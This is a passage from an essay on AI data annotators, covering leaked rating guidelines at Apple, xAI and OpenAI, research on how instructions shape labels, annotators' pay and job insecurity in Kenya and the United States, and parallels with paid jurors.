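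The evidence about Apple comes from a leak that the company partly disputes. In 2025 Politico reported on guidelines that Apple had given to TransPerfect, a translation and data company with about 200 people in Barcelona annotating for Apple's AI models. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Politico compared a version used from 2024 to early 2025 with one that Apple issued in March 2025. MobileSyrup (2025) noted that the new version came shortly after Donald Trump's return to the presidency. Apple had removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", and had added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of "sensitive" topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. Annotators received more detailed directions on questions about Trump, but Politico found no change in how the model should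 ultimately behave towards him.

Apple replied that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false", and that it updates its topics regularly. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also denied the report, saying that the firm had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, treated the revision as routine too.

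Neither reply, as quoted by 9to5Mac, disputes the edits, so Apple probably made them, but its motive is unproven. Apple also said that it trains its own models and uses outside vendors to evaluate them, so the guidelines may have affected its testing more than its training. For representation, though, Apple's motive matters less than who could make the change. Even if the raters in Barcelona kept all their opinions from February to March, they would still have had to judge an answer about diversity policies differently.

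The evidence on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is weaker because it comes second-hand from another leak. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI had told its annotators, whom it calls "tutors", to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. Under the onboarding documents, Grok was not to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, drawing on the same investigation, adds that xAI told its reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on progressive topics such as feminism and socialism.

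### One request, three questions

The fossil-fuel request in OpenAI's guidelines shows how much depends on the wording of an annotator's task. Suppose a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the chatbot writes a persuasive essay about cheap, reliable electricity for poor countries. The annotator who reads it campaigns against new gas plants. The company could ask her any of three questions, each fitting a different part of Coyne's account of what annotators are for.

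The company could ask a rater whether an essay arguing a position on gas plants or a refusal better fits its policy. She picks the essay because the guidelines allow such arguments. Her opinion of gas plants is irrelevant, and if she had picked the refusal, a supervisor could have pointed to the rule and corrected her.

The company could instead ask the rater whether most people would find the essay offensive. She thinks about her relatives and colleagues and answers no. She is now estimating other people's opinions, and a survey could show that she is wrong.

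If the company asked whether the system should be able to write the essay at all, she might say no, because a chatbot with millions of users shouldn't produce such material on demand. A neighbour who works at a refinery might say yes. No rule or survey could prove either of them wrong, because the company would be asking them to decide what the system should do.

The same woman has therefore approved the essay under the company's guidelines, judged it inoffensive to most people and voted to forbid it, without contradicting herself, because she was answering a different question each time. If a company kept only her ticks and crosses and later called them "human preferences", it would hide which question each one answered.

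### How much the annotator's identity matters

If an annotator's own judgment counts, replacing her with someone else should sometimes change the verdict. An experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) can be used to estimate how often. It predates today's chatbots and concerns hate speech on Twitter, but the task was close to what annotators do with a model's replies.

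The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 posts as hateful or not. To encourage disagreement, the researchers chose posts on which three annotators in an earlier project had split two to one.

They asked one group whether they personally felt that a post was hateful and told them to ignore what others might think. They asked a second group whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, gave them detailed guidelines and told them to set their own feelings aside. They asked the third group the same question as the second, but gave them only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

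| Group | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) corrects for the agreement that people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published figures imply that raters in the personal-opinion group would have agreed about 67 per cent of the time by chance. They actually agreed 73.9 per cent of the time, only a fifth of the way from chance to full agreement. The group with detailed guidelines got nearly four-fifths of the way.

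The agreement column also shows how often replacing an annotator would change the verdict on a post. Swapping one member of the personal-opinion group for another would change it about 26 times in 100, compared with about 6 times in 100 in the group with detailed guidelines. Recruiting a representative sample to apply such guidelines would be expensive and would change very few verdicts.

Raters in the short-definition group had to apply a standard, yet they disagreed with one another as much as raters who were giving their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. A company that gives raters only a sentence or two about harmlessness may therefore collect their personal opinions while believing that they applied its policy.

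The researchers included the short-definition group to separate the effect of long guidelines from the effect of the question's wording. This comparison is flawed because, according to the full prompts, only the group with detailed guidelines was told to disregard its feelings. Some of the rise in agreement could come from that instruction, although it seems unlikely to account for a jump from 0.15 to 0.78. The experiment also used criteria for hate speech, which most people are willing to apply. It does not test whether annotators would resist a guideline that offended their politics.

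The examples in guidelines can influence annotators even where there is no rule. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied 14 sets of test questions that crowdworkers had written to measure how well models understand language. On average, 73 per cent of the sample questions in a set's instructions followed one dominant word pattern, as did about 61 per cent of the questions the crowdworkers wrote. In one set, variations on "What is the name" made up 36 per cent of the samples and nearly 60 per cent of the crowdworkers' questions.

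Parmar and colleagues tested whether the crowdworkers might have chosen these forms anyway because they suited the task. They asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. With samples, 68 per cent of the students' questions about the length of an event followed the "how long" pattern, compared with 38 per cent without. On the other task, the dominant pattern accounted for 32 per cent of questions with samples and 8 per cent without. The exact percentages mean little with so few students, but the dominant pattern was more common with samples in both tasks.

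These findings concern phrasing, and political opinions may not pass from instructions to annotators as easily as "how long" does. But annotators write model answers as well as rating them, and an answer's form can carry a political judgment. If every sample answer on a disputed subject gives each side one paragraph, annotators may well do the same when a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, even though no rule told them to treat that question as open. Parmar and colleagues recommend using many varied samples and showing each annotator a different random selection, which would also make a company less likely to spread one political style by accident.

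### Why annotators need instructions

A company that wants the public's judgment should still give its annotators instructions, because without them annotators do not all answer the same question. Asked whether the fossil-fuel essay is biased, one annotator may take "biased" to mean false and another to mean one-sided. If they then disagree, the company has learned nothing about their politics. Courts instruct jurors on the law for a similar reason, and few people conclude that the verdict belongs to the judge. However, a judge has no stake in the case, whereas an AI company writes the rules for judging its own product.

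Annotators may also need background. Someone in Barcelona who rates answers about American diversity policies has to know what the policies are. Telling her does not compromise her independence, though the choice of what to tell her can favour one side.

Collecting representative opinions also costs more than applying a policy, because it requires more annotators. When annotators follow detailed guidelines, one person's verdict usually matches what others would say. But when they give their own opinions, Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. They mention a project that collected judgments from 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples. OpenAI usually had one judge per comparison for InstructGPT, which is enough to apply a policy but not to find out what a population thinks.

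Röttger and colleagues also argue that written guidelines create accountability, because people can read the belief a company has built into its data and object to it. This is an advantage over an unwritten policy that supervisors pass on in meetings, but only if the company publishes the guidelines. Outsiders learned of the 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators in 2021 through a whistleblower, and of Apple's through a leak. By publishing in 2023, OpenAI gave users something specific to dispute, which was more useful to them than a general assurance of neutrality.

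### Defining the question and supplying the answer

Instructions are compatible with independent judgment if they define the question without supplying the answer. This means that two people with opposed politics could both follow them faithfully and still disagree about the point that divides them.

OpenAI's rules for its models included both general principles and specific answers. According to the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company was training its models to follow the document's principles, but the models in use did not yet fully do so. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes a general rule to represent significant viewpoints fairly "without imposing an editorial stance". The *Model Spec* also has a sample answer to the question "Do Black lives matter?", which is an unequivocal yes. Two people following the general rule could still disagree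 about what is fair, whereas the sample specifies the answer.

Most of the instructions in these cases fall somewhere between the extremes:

| Instruction | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find this post hateful (Röttger and colleagues) | The subject | The verdict |
| Avoid taking a position on controversial topics (OpenAI) | That the chatbot should stay neutral | Which topics are controversial, and whether a reply takes sides |
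| Treat vaccines as a sensitive topic (Apple, according to Politico) | That answers about vaccines need special care | Whether an answer is careful enough |
| Look for "woke ideology" (xAI, according to Business Insider) | That this is a fault worth finding | Which replies show it |
| Do not claim that both sides have merit when they do not (xAI, according to Business Insider) | That false balance is a fault | Which debates have only one good side |
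| Answer yes to "Do Black lives matter?" (TechRadar, on OpenAI's rules for its models) | The answer | Only whether the reply gives it |

OpenAI's neutrality rule settles questions that the public disputes, such as whether a chatbot should say who won an election, though it looks like the least political item. Under the rule, an annotator who believes that silence misleads voters has to mark down the answer she thinks is right. xAI's rule against false balance gives her more discretion, since she must decide which debates have two good sides unless the company has already told her.

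If "vaccines" is a single entry on a list of sensitive topics, annotators may treat the factual question of whether vaccines cause autism as a matter of opinion, along with the policy question of whether schools should require vaccination. It would be better to give annotators the answer to the factual question, because that answer would come from people who know the evidence and nobody would lose a right to decide.

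Asking annotators to look for one kind of fault can distort the results even when every annotator judges honestly. Suppose that, among a thousand replies, 50 lean too far left and 50 too far right. Annotators asked to look for replies that lean too far left might catch 40 of them and happen to notice 20 that lean too far right. The model would then appear to err to the left twice as often as to the right, although the two errors are equally common. The company would have determined the overall result by choosing what to ask, even though the annotators made each judgment themselves.

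Even xAI, which is unusually open about its politics, has disowned an instruction that steered its chatbot towards a political answer. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee and called the change "obviously not in line with our values". The company withdrew it. Users could discover this instruction by questioning Grok because it was given to the model, but they can't discover what xAI tells its annotators this way.

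Companies could make it easier to see how much of a verdict comes from the annotators' own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), a paper on annotation methods, points out that annotators normally do not record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they do so for every item. If they could also mark when no guideline applied and they used their own judgment, a company could count how often its rules had decided the verdict.

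A company could also ask the same annotators two of the three questions about the fossil-fuel essay: whether it fits the policy, and whether the system should be able to write it. The company could use the answers to the first question to train the model to follow its policy, and publish the answers to the second to show how far that policy departed from the annotators' own views. This would stop the company from passing off its policy as the annotators' opinion, though it would not make them representatives of the public. The annotators would have to be sure that they would not lose work for giving an unwelcome answer to the second question.

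## Data workers in Kenya and the United States

How freely annotators can give an unwelcome answer depends on who employs them, on what terms, and who decides whether they will have work next month. AI companies usually hire a vendor to find the annotators, pay them and check their work.

### From the AI company to the annotator

SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, mapped this market in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026). *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that SOMO counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms, which employ people directly. One of the best known was Sama, a San Francisco company whose workers were mostly in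 Kenya. Other intermediaries are online platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier, where people work as independent contractors, usually for a fee per task. Some contracts also pass through subsidiaries or shell companies, so a worker with a complaint may have to pursue a firm that has no physical office.

A client can direct the work closely without employing the workers. Grace (not her real name), a Kenyan whom Arends interviewed, helped train Meta's AI systems at Sama. Meta's software recorded everything from her daily output to her bathroom breaks, while Sama's recorded her attendance. Other clients may know nothing about their annotators. A business that rents computing from Amazon can also hire annotators through vendors that Amazon recommends, and SOMO's researchers found no sign that such services screen vendors for how they treat workers.

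The contracts favour the client. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) reports SOMO's finding that a single technology company could account for 48 per cent of a vendor's profits, whereas Amazon had 18 data-work suppliers to choose from. A vendor that dependent on one client can hardly refuse a lower price or a tighter deadline, and its workers bear the consequences. Google ended its contract with Appen, a large platform company, after US workers demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour.

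Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling, and Scale AI said that platforms let people choose when and how much they work. None of these replies concerns the client's freedom to drop a vendor. Coyne's authority model would require a company to bind itself to follow its annotators' decisions, and a company that can drop a vendor abruptly has not done so.

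### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama's work for OpenAI, which began in November 2021, is the best-known case. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME magazine, is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people in Kenya read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of toxic text, which it later added to ChatGPT.

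OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior workers, who were the majority, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 after tax, and the senior workers who checked their labels could earn up to $2. Sama disputed these figures, saying workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 and that the $12.50 also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. Three workers recalled a quota of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, but Sama said it was 70.

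All four workers said that the material had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists, individually or in groups, at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

Junior workers also earned commission for meeting targets, including one for accuracy. In this kind of work, an accurate label is largely the label the client would have chosen. One worker was unsure whether a story counted as sexual violence, because a character who had clearly not consented at first later seemed to respond willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers, but Perrigo found no record of an answer. She evidently took the decision to be OpenAI's, as one would expect under Coyne's extension model.

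Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked for illegal images in its instructions for a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. When managers said that Sama no longer wanted to expose workers to disturbing content, the workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, and some lost their jobs.

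### Kenya in 2026

Sama stopped moderating social media posts in March 2023 but went on labelling data for AI, including for Meta. That year it invited Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford University that scores employers, to assess its working conditions. Fairwork gave Sama five points out of ten in 2023, after Sama promised reforms, and three in a follow-up based partly on interviews with 32 workers (Fairwork 2025). Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey its whole workforce, so they recruited workers through unions, other contacts and a public appeal. The researchers did not intend the sample to be representative.

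From August 2025, Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238. Fairwork found that this was above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of what a worker with dependants needs. Sama gave workers written contracts that generally lasted as long as their project. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), by Germany's development agency GIZ, reports that many data workers in Asia and Africa have no written terms of employment.

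Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to workers who had been there for several years, and paid no severance when a contract expired. Between contracts, workers waited "on the bench" without wages, hoping that Sama would take them back. They told Fairwork that they worked longer hours and kept quiet about problems because they feared being left there.

In April 2026, Meta ended a major contract with Sama, and Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people. Sama had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Grace, who had worked for Sama for more than ten years and earned about $230 a month before tax, told Arends that managers blamed the loss of the contract on a Swedish newspaper's report about the intimate footage that Meta's smart glasses capture. She said Meta emptied the workers' task queues around midnight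 on the day the report appeared, and that there was then a search for whoever had talked to the journalists. Neither company responded to Arends.

By November, Sama was closing down. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that the company had told its creditors it was selling its assets. Sama had promised Fairwork that complaints would not count against workers when their contracts came up for renewal, but that promise no longer has any effect because the company will not be renewing contracts.

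Former Facebook content moderators, not annotators, brought the largest lawsuit. About 200 of them are seeking $1.6 billion over low pay, long hours and poor mental health support, and the case was continuing in April, according to the Associated Press (2026). Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and provided unlimited mental health support, while Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard. The case matters to annotators because it tests whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Because Sama is in liquidation, the workers have more reason to pursue Meta.

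Kenyan annotators also have their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. It gained 339 members in its first week (Computer Weekly, *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*) and had about 1,100 by June 2026. It campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements (Koebler 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). Kenya has no law on annotation work, so the association is working with the Ministry of Labour to draft a code of conduct for employers.

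The association helped survey 57 data workers for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). In the previous month, women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) from their main employer or platform, and men 26,107 (roughly $200). Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and no women earned enough to cover WageIndicator's estimate of their living and working costs. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. The survey was small and voluntary. Nine in ten respondents feared for their future, perhaps partly because they were surveyed during the layoffs at Sama.

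The association has had some success. CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm, now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects. WageIndicator treats this as progress, which suggests how little security annotators had before. The association can also claim to represent data workers, because they join it to have it speak for them. It could bargain over their pay or object to their instructions. But its members have neither sought nor received the public's permission to decide how chatbots should behave.

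### Annotators in the United States

Low pay and unpaid waiting also affect annotators in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by members of the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

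Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker on the median wage and hours who waits three unpaid hours a week earns $13.59 for each hour at her desk, and one who waits eight earns $11.76. Unpaid training reduces the rate further.

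The study also suggests that working conditions affect the quality of the work. About 87 per cent of the workers regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half thought the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained that evaluation was unclear. A worker who does not know how her employer scores her cannot tell whether she lost access to tasks because she was careless or because she disagreed with a reviewer. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so the percentages might not hold for all US annotators.

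Experts earn more. AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, Malay speakers and people who can discuss computer code in Spanish. Rates differ greatly even among language experts. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* mentions $23 an hour for Finnish and $5.64 for Bulgarian.

A high advertised rate does not guarantee that a contractor will receive it. In US lawsuits, workers have accused Scale AI, which owns Outlier, of failing to pay them, wrongly classifying them as contractors and exposing them to traumatic material without enough protection. According to Gazetteer SF, a local news site, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into the company in May 2025, on the same day that a former worker filed another suit over pay. Scale AI would not discuss the cases with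 AFP, but said that it warns people about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates.

Many annotators want to keep the work, but on better terms. The workers in the CWA study valued its flexibility and accessibility. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that technology companies gave people work and should find out what the conditions were like. He also said that ordinary employers did not recognise his experience, which makes the work hard to leave. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told Arends that she would expect good pay and protection if Meta employed her directly.

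### Fairness, independence and representation

This work raises three separate questions: whether employers treat annotators fairly, whether annotators' judgments are independent, and whether annotators can represent anyone else.

Treating a worker unfairly does not make her judgments false. A Sama worker who earned $1.40 an hour and labelled a description of a murder as violent labelled it correctly. Her employer may have owed her more money and better care, but it would owe her these however accurate her labels were.

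Some bad working conditions can still lead to bad judgments. Dias found that Appen's workers in Brazil checked 40 posts and advertisements an hour for Meta, including some about politics or floods. They had about 90 seconds for each and little guidance, and many asked ChatGPT for help. Meta was therefore sometimes buying the output of another company's model when it believed it was buying human judgment. The low pay was a separate wrong, since a well-paid person with 90 seconds and poor guidance might have done the same.

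Good pay does not make a worker representative of the public. Suppose Outlier gave a biologist $200 an hour, a pension and a permanent contract, and promised never to penalise her for an honest answer. She would have a fair job and could judge independently, but she would still be someone with a biology degree who had applied for work on a website, and the public would have no more say over the chatbot than before. Conversely, a company could recruit a representative sample by drawing people at random from the whole country, and still treat them unfairly by cheating them of their wages.

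Fairness and independence are more closely connected, because insecure workers have more to lose by disagreeing.

### What it costs to disagree

An annotator may prefer reply X but believe there is a probability q that the reviewer wants reply Y. If her answer differs from the reviewer's, she loses L in expected earnings, perhaps because the mismatch lowers the score that decides whether she gets another contract. Answering honestly gives her things like self-respect and pride in the work, which are worth h to her in money.

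If she reports X, she gains h but expects to lose qL, because the reviewer probably wants Y. If she reports Y, she expects to lose (1 − q)L, because the reviewer might want X after all. She does better by reporting X only if

h − qL > −(1 − q)L, which simplifies to h > (2q − 1)L.

Suppose that q is 0.8 and that disagreeing carries a 1 per cent risk of losing $500, so that L is $5. She will then give her honest answer only if honesty is worth more than $3 to her. At Sama's 2025 salary floor, $500 was about two months' pay, and $3 was more than a quarter of a day's. The smallest value of h at which she is honest changes with both q and L:

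| Chance that the reviewer wants Y (q) | L = $1 | L = $5 | L = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $0.20 | $1 | $4 |
| 80% | $0.60 | $3 | $12 |
| 95% | $0.90 | $4.50 | $18 |

A worker who cannot guess what the reviewer wants gains nothing by pretending to agree. Clear guidelines and examples make the reviewer's preference easier to guess, which gives her more reason to hide her view when she disagrees with them. US workers resent unclear evaluation with good reason. It would weaken the incentive to conform, but only if it left them with no idea of the reviewer's preference, and workers who know that the client is a US technology company may feel able to guess.

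Raising pay does not remove the incentive. For a US worker on the CWA study's median earnings, two months' pay is about $3,770. A 1 per cent risk of losing it makes L about $38 and the threshold about $23, again roughly a quarter of a day's pay. Higher wages help if they let workers build up savings or if other jobs are easy to find, because losing the contract then does less harm. Severance pay and permanent contracts reduce L directly. A flat fee that does not depend on the answer, like a juror's, brings L close to zero, provided the answer does not affect future work either.

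A 1 per cent risk is realistic only for an occasional, conspicuous disagreement. Someone who preferred the "wrong" reply seven times a shift, and said so each time, would have about a 71 per cent chance of losing the $500 over 22 shifts. Even if she always reported Y, the chance would be 27 per cent. Few vendors could keep a workforce on those terms. In practice, a single disagreement probably does little damage, and workers worry more about a falling average.

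The same incentive does less harm on questions of fact. An annotator who expects the reviewer to know the right dose of a medicine, and answers accordingly, will usually give the right dose. But the reviewer doesn't know better than the annotator whether a chatbot should argue for a ban on abortion. If annotators answer that question as they think the reviewer would, the company learns what its workers believe it prefers, and may mistake this for what they think about abortion.

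### Do workers answer this way?

Annotators' accounts show that their income depends on their measured performance, and sometimes specifically on accuracy. Sama paid commission for accuracy on the OpenAI project. A worker whom Fairwork calls David said Sama had renewed his contracts since 2021 based on his performance scores. Kings Korodi, a co-founder of the Nairobi group Techworker Community Africa, told Arends that accuracy scores and productivity measures affected people's income and whether they kept their jobs.

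Workers also said they were afraid to speak up. One told Fairwork that Sama's staff had tried to raise concerns but feared losing their jobs, and another said that managers answered complaints about pay by pointing out how many people would take the job. These fears concerned pay and hours, not the labels. One could infer that workers who keep quiet about overtime may also keep quiet about a guideline they think is biased.

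None of these accounts describes an annotator who preferred one answer and reported another, so they are evidence of the incentive but not of how annotators respond to it. Some annotators may be stubborn enough to ignore it. Others may sincerely defer to a reviewer they think knows better, which is honest but still means their judgment is not independent. Much of the work at Sama also involved labelling images, where the client's definition of a pedestrian or a piece of clothing is supposed to prevail.

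An AI company could test the effect fairly cheaply by giving the same contested political questions to two randomly chosen groups of annotators. It would pay one group a flat fee and tell the other that future work depended on matching a reviewer's answers. If the second group's answers moved towards what its members thought the reviewer wanted, the company would know roughly how much of its existing data to distrust. It could then exclude contested questions from annotators' scores and tell annotators which questions counted.

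### Whom offshore workers could represent

Suppose a company sells a chatbot only in the United States and pays people in Nairobi to compare its replies. If these workers are applying the company's policy, it matters little where they live, as long as they understand the policy and the replies. They may also provide good evidence on questions of fact, since a Kenyan doctor knows as much about fevers in newborns as an American one. They are less likely to know whether people in Ohio would find a joke about their governor offensive.

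The Kenyan workers could not decide on the American public's behalf, however. How a chatbot should discuss US abortion law should be decided by people who live under that law or use the chatbot, and Americans would have no more reason to defer to a panel of Kenyans than Kenyans would have to defer to Americans. The Kenyans' judgment might be better than the Americans' own, but that would be a reason to ask for their advice, not to let them decide.

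Offshore workers sometimes come from the same region as the users. The Facebook moderators in Nairobi came from several African countries and screened posts from users across Africa, according to the Associated Press. They probably understood the languages and politics better than a team in California would have. That made them better at applying Meta's standards, but it didn't give African users a say in setting them.

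If a chatbot has users all over the world, Kenyan annotators belong to the relevant public, but Kenyans are a small part of it. In a random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population, about seven would be Kenyan, about 40 American and nearly 180 Indian. A company might instead sample its users, which would increase the share from countries where more people are online, or include people who are affected by the product but never use it. Each choice defines a different public, and the people a vendor pays are not a representative sample of any of them.

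Pay rates affect who is on that payroll. Dias found a project that offered people in the United States $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7 for photographs and short videos of their identity documents. If payments for opinions differed as much, $1,000 would buy answers from 40 Americans, 111 Brazilians or 142 Indians. Companies also move work between countries. A Kenyan annotator quoted by Privacy International said that tasks were becoming scarce as the work moved to places such as Nepal and the Philippines. It is hard to argue that annotators speak for the public when a vendor can replace them with cheaper workers in another country.

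Offshore annotators, whom American companies would otherwise ignore, gain influence only to the extent that they can use their own judgment. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that Kenyan annotators who apply detailed guidelines add very little judgment of their own.

A worldwide public also makes authorisation harder. Americans or Kenyans could ask their own legislature to set up a representative panel, but there is no world legislature to set up a global one. A single worldwide vote would let the most populous countries outvote the rest on matters such as how a chatbot should talk to a gay teenager. A company could instead use a separate panel in each country and let the chatbot's behaviour vary, but then a majority in one country could deny the teenager an answer he would have received across the border. Better wages or contracts for annotators would not resolve that conflict.

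### Secrecy

People who represent the public should be able to tell it what they decided and why. Annotators often cannot do this because vendors require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Dias quotes an Appen rule against discussing confidential information in outside "groups or chats". Training materials are confidential too, so a worker who thinks a guideline is politically biased may break her contract by showing it to anyone.

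Many annotators do not know whom they work for. According to Privacy International, Kenyans working through the platform Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it and saw projects only under code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Some did not know what they were training the AI to do. Dias cites an investigation that found that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen. Such workers could at most be what Salkin calls unwitting representatives. They cannot explain a decision to the people it affects if they do not know who those people are, or that there was a decision.

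Vendors have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Annotators may see unreleased products or, as with Meta's glasses, recordings of strangers in private moments. Naming annotators could also expose them to harassment, particularly over political questions. But vendors can protect individuals without hiding the whole process. A secret ballot conceals how each person voted, while the question, the rules on who could vote and the result are all public. An annotation company could similarly publish its questions, the make-up of its workforce and the distribution of answers.

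Long chains of contractors make it even harder to find someone who will answer for the work. OpenAI referred questions about pay and mental health to Sama, and according to Arends, Meta said Sama was the workers' employer. Users face a similar problem, because annotators must keep their work confidential and the vendor can say it followed the client's instructions. The client wrote or approved those instructions and can release annotators from their promise of confidentiality. It could let them say what they had to judge, what guidance they received and whether a reviewer overruled them, while keeping its unreleased models and users' recordings confidential.

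## Paid jurors

Courts also pay jurors for their judgment, instruct them and dismiss some after questioning, yet few people think a verdict belongs to whoever paid for it. *Juror Compensation in the United States* (Clark, 2022) reports that every US state pays its jurors, and that almost all pay far less per day than a minimum-wage job would.

### Why the fee does not buy the verdict

Jurors do not apply for the job. In Texas, for example, counties draw names from a randomised list of people who are registered to vote or hold a driving licence or state identity card, according to the Harris County Office of County Administration's *Increasing Jury Duty Appearance and Response Rates*. A statute sets their pay, so neither the judge nor the prosecutor controls it, and jurors receive the same amount whether they vote guilty or not guilty. In California, according to a state Senate analysis, the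 fee is $15 a day from the second day of service, and public employees who keep their salary while serving do not receive it.

Most jurors serve for only one trial, so the court has no future work to withhold from a juror who annoys the judge. Sama's workers in Nairobi, by contrast, depended on the company to renew their contracts. Jurors also deliberate in private, without the judge or the lawyers. US courts generally don't let jurors testify later about their discussions, with exceptions for matters such as bribery and clear racial bias.

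The law did not always protect jurors from the judge. In 1664 the English judge John Kelyng fined the members of a London jury 100 marks each, about £67, for refusing to convict people accused of attending a Quaker meeting, according to the blog of the barristers' chambers 6KBW. Like an annotator who knows what the reviewer wants, those jurors had an incentive to give the expected answer, but their penalty for disagreeing was far larger.

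In 1670 another London jury refused to convict William Penn and William Mead, two Quakers charged with unlawful assembly. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bushell's Case*, the jurors held out for three days without food, and the court then fined and imprisoned them. One of them, Edward Bushel, challenged his imprisonment, and Chief Justice John Vaughan freed him.

In the *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*, printed in Howell's State Trials, Vaughan argued that a judge cannot tell whether jurors have gone against the evidence. This was because jurors then came from the neighbourhood and might know things that no witness had mentioned, and because two honest people can draw opposite conclusions from the same testimony. If jurors had to adopt the judge's view of the facts, there would be no point in having them. His point about honest disagreement applies equally to annotators judging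 an open question.

This protection has limits. Stern points out in *Between Local Knowledge and National Politics* that Vaughan did not defend a right to disregard the law. Courts can still punish a juror who takes a bribe, and a US judge can set aside a conviction that the evidence does not support. But a judge cannot set aside a jury's acquittal, and the state cannot try the defendant again for the same offence.

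A flat daily fee puts pressure on jurors to finish quickly if it is lower than their wages. A full-time worker on California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50 an hour would normally earn $2,640 in 20 working days. If she spent those days on a jury and her employer stopped paying her, she would receive $285 in jury fees. Parking near the San Diego courthouse would cost her at least $500, at the prices given in CalMatters' *California courts owe defendants a jury of their peers* (2025). Her fee would not depend on the verdict, but she would have good reason to join the majority if that ended the trial sooner.

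### Does higher pay change who serves?

Low fees also keep people off juries. Denise Smith Amos, who wrote the CalMatters article, served on the jury in a four-week murder trial in San Diego. During selection, a young man told the judge that he had been looking for work for months, a woman said she could not afford several weeks of child care, and another man was unsure he would still have a job after two weeks. None of the three served. Nearly all the jurors had attended college, whereas the defendant had the equivalent of a high school education and had long been unemployed.

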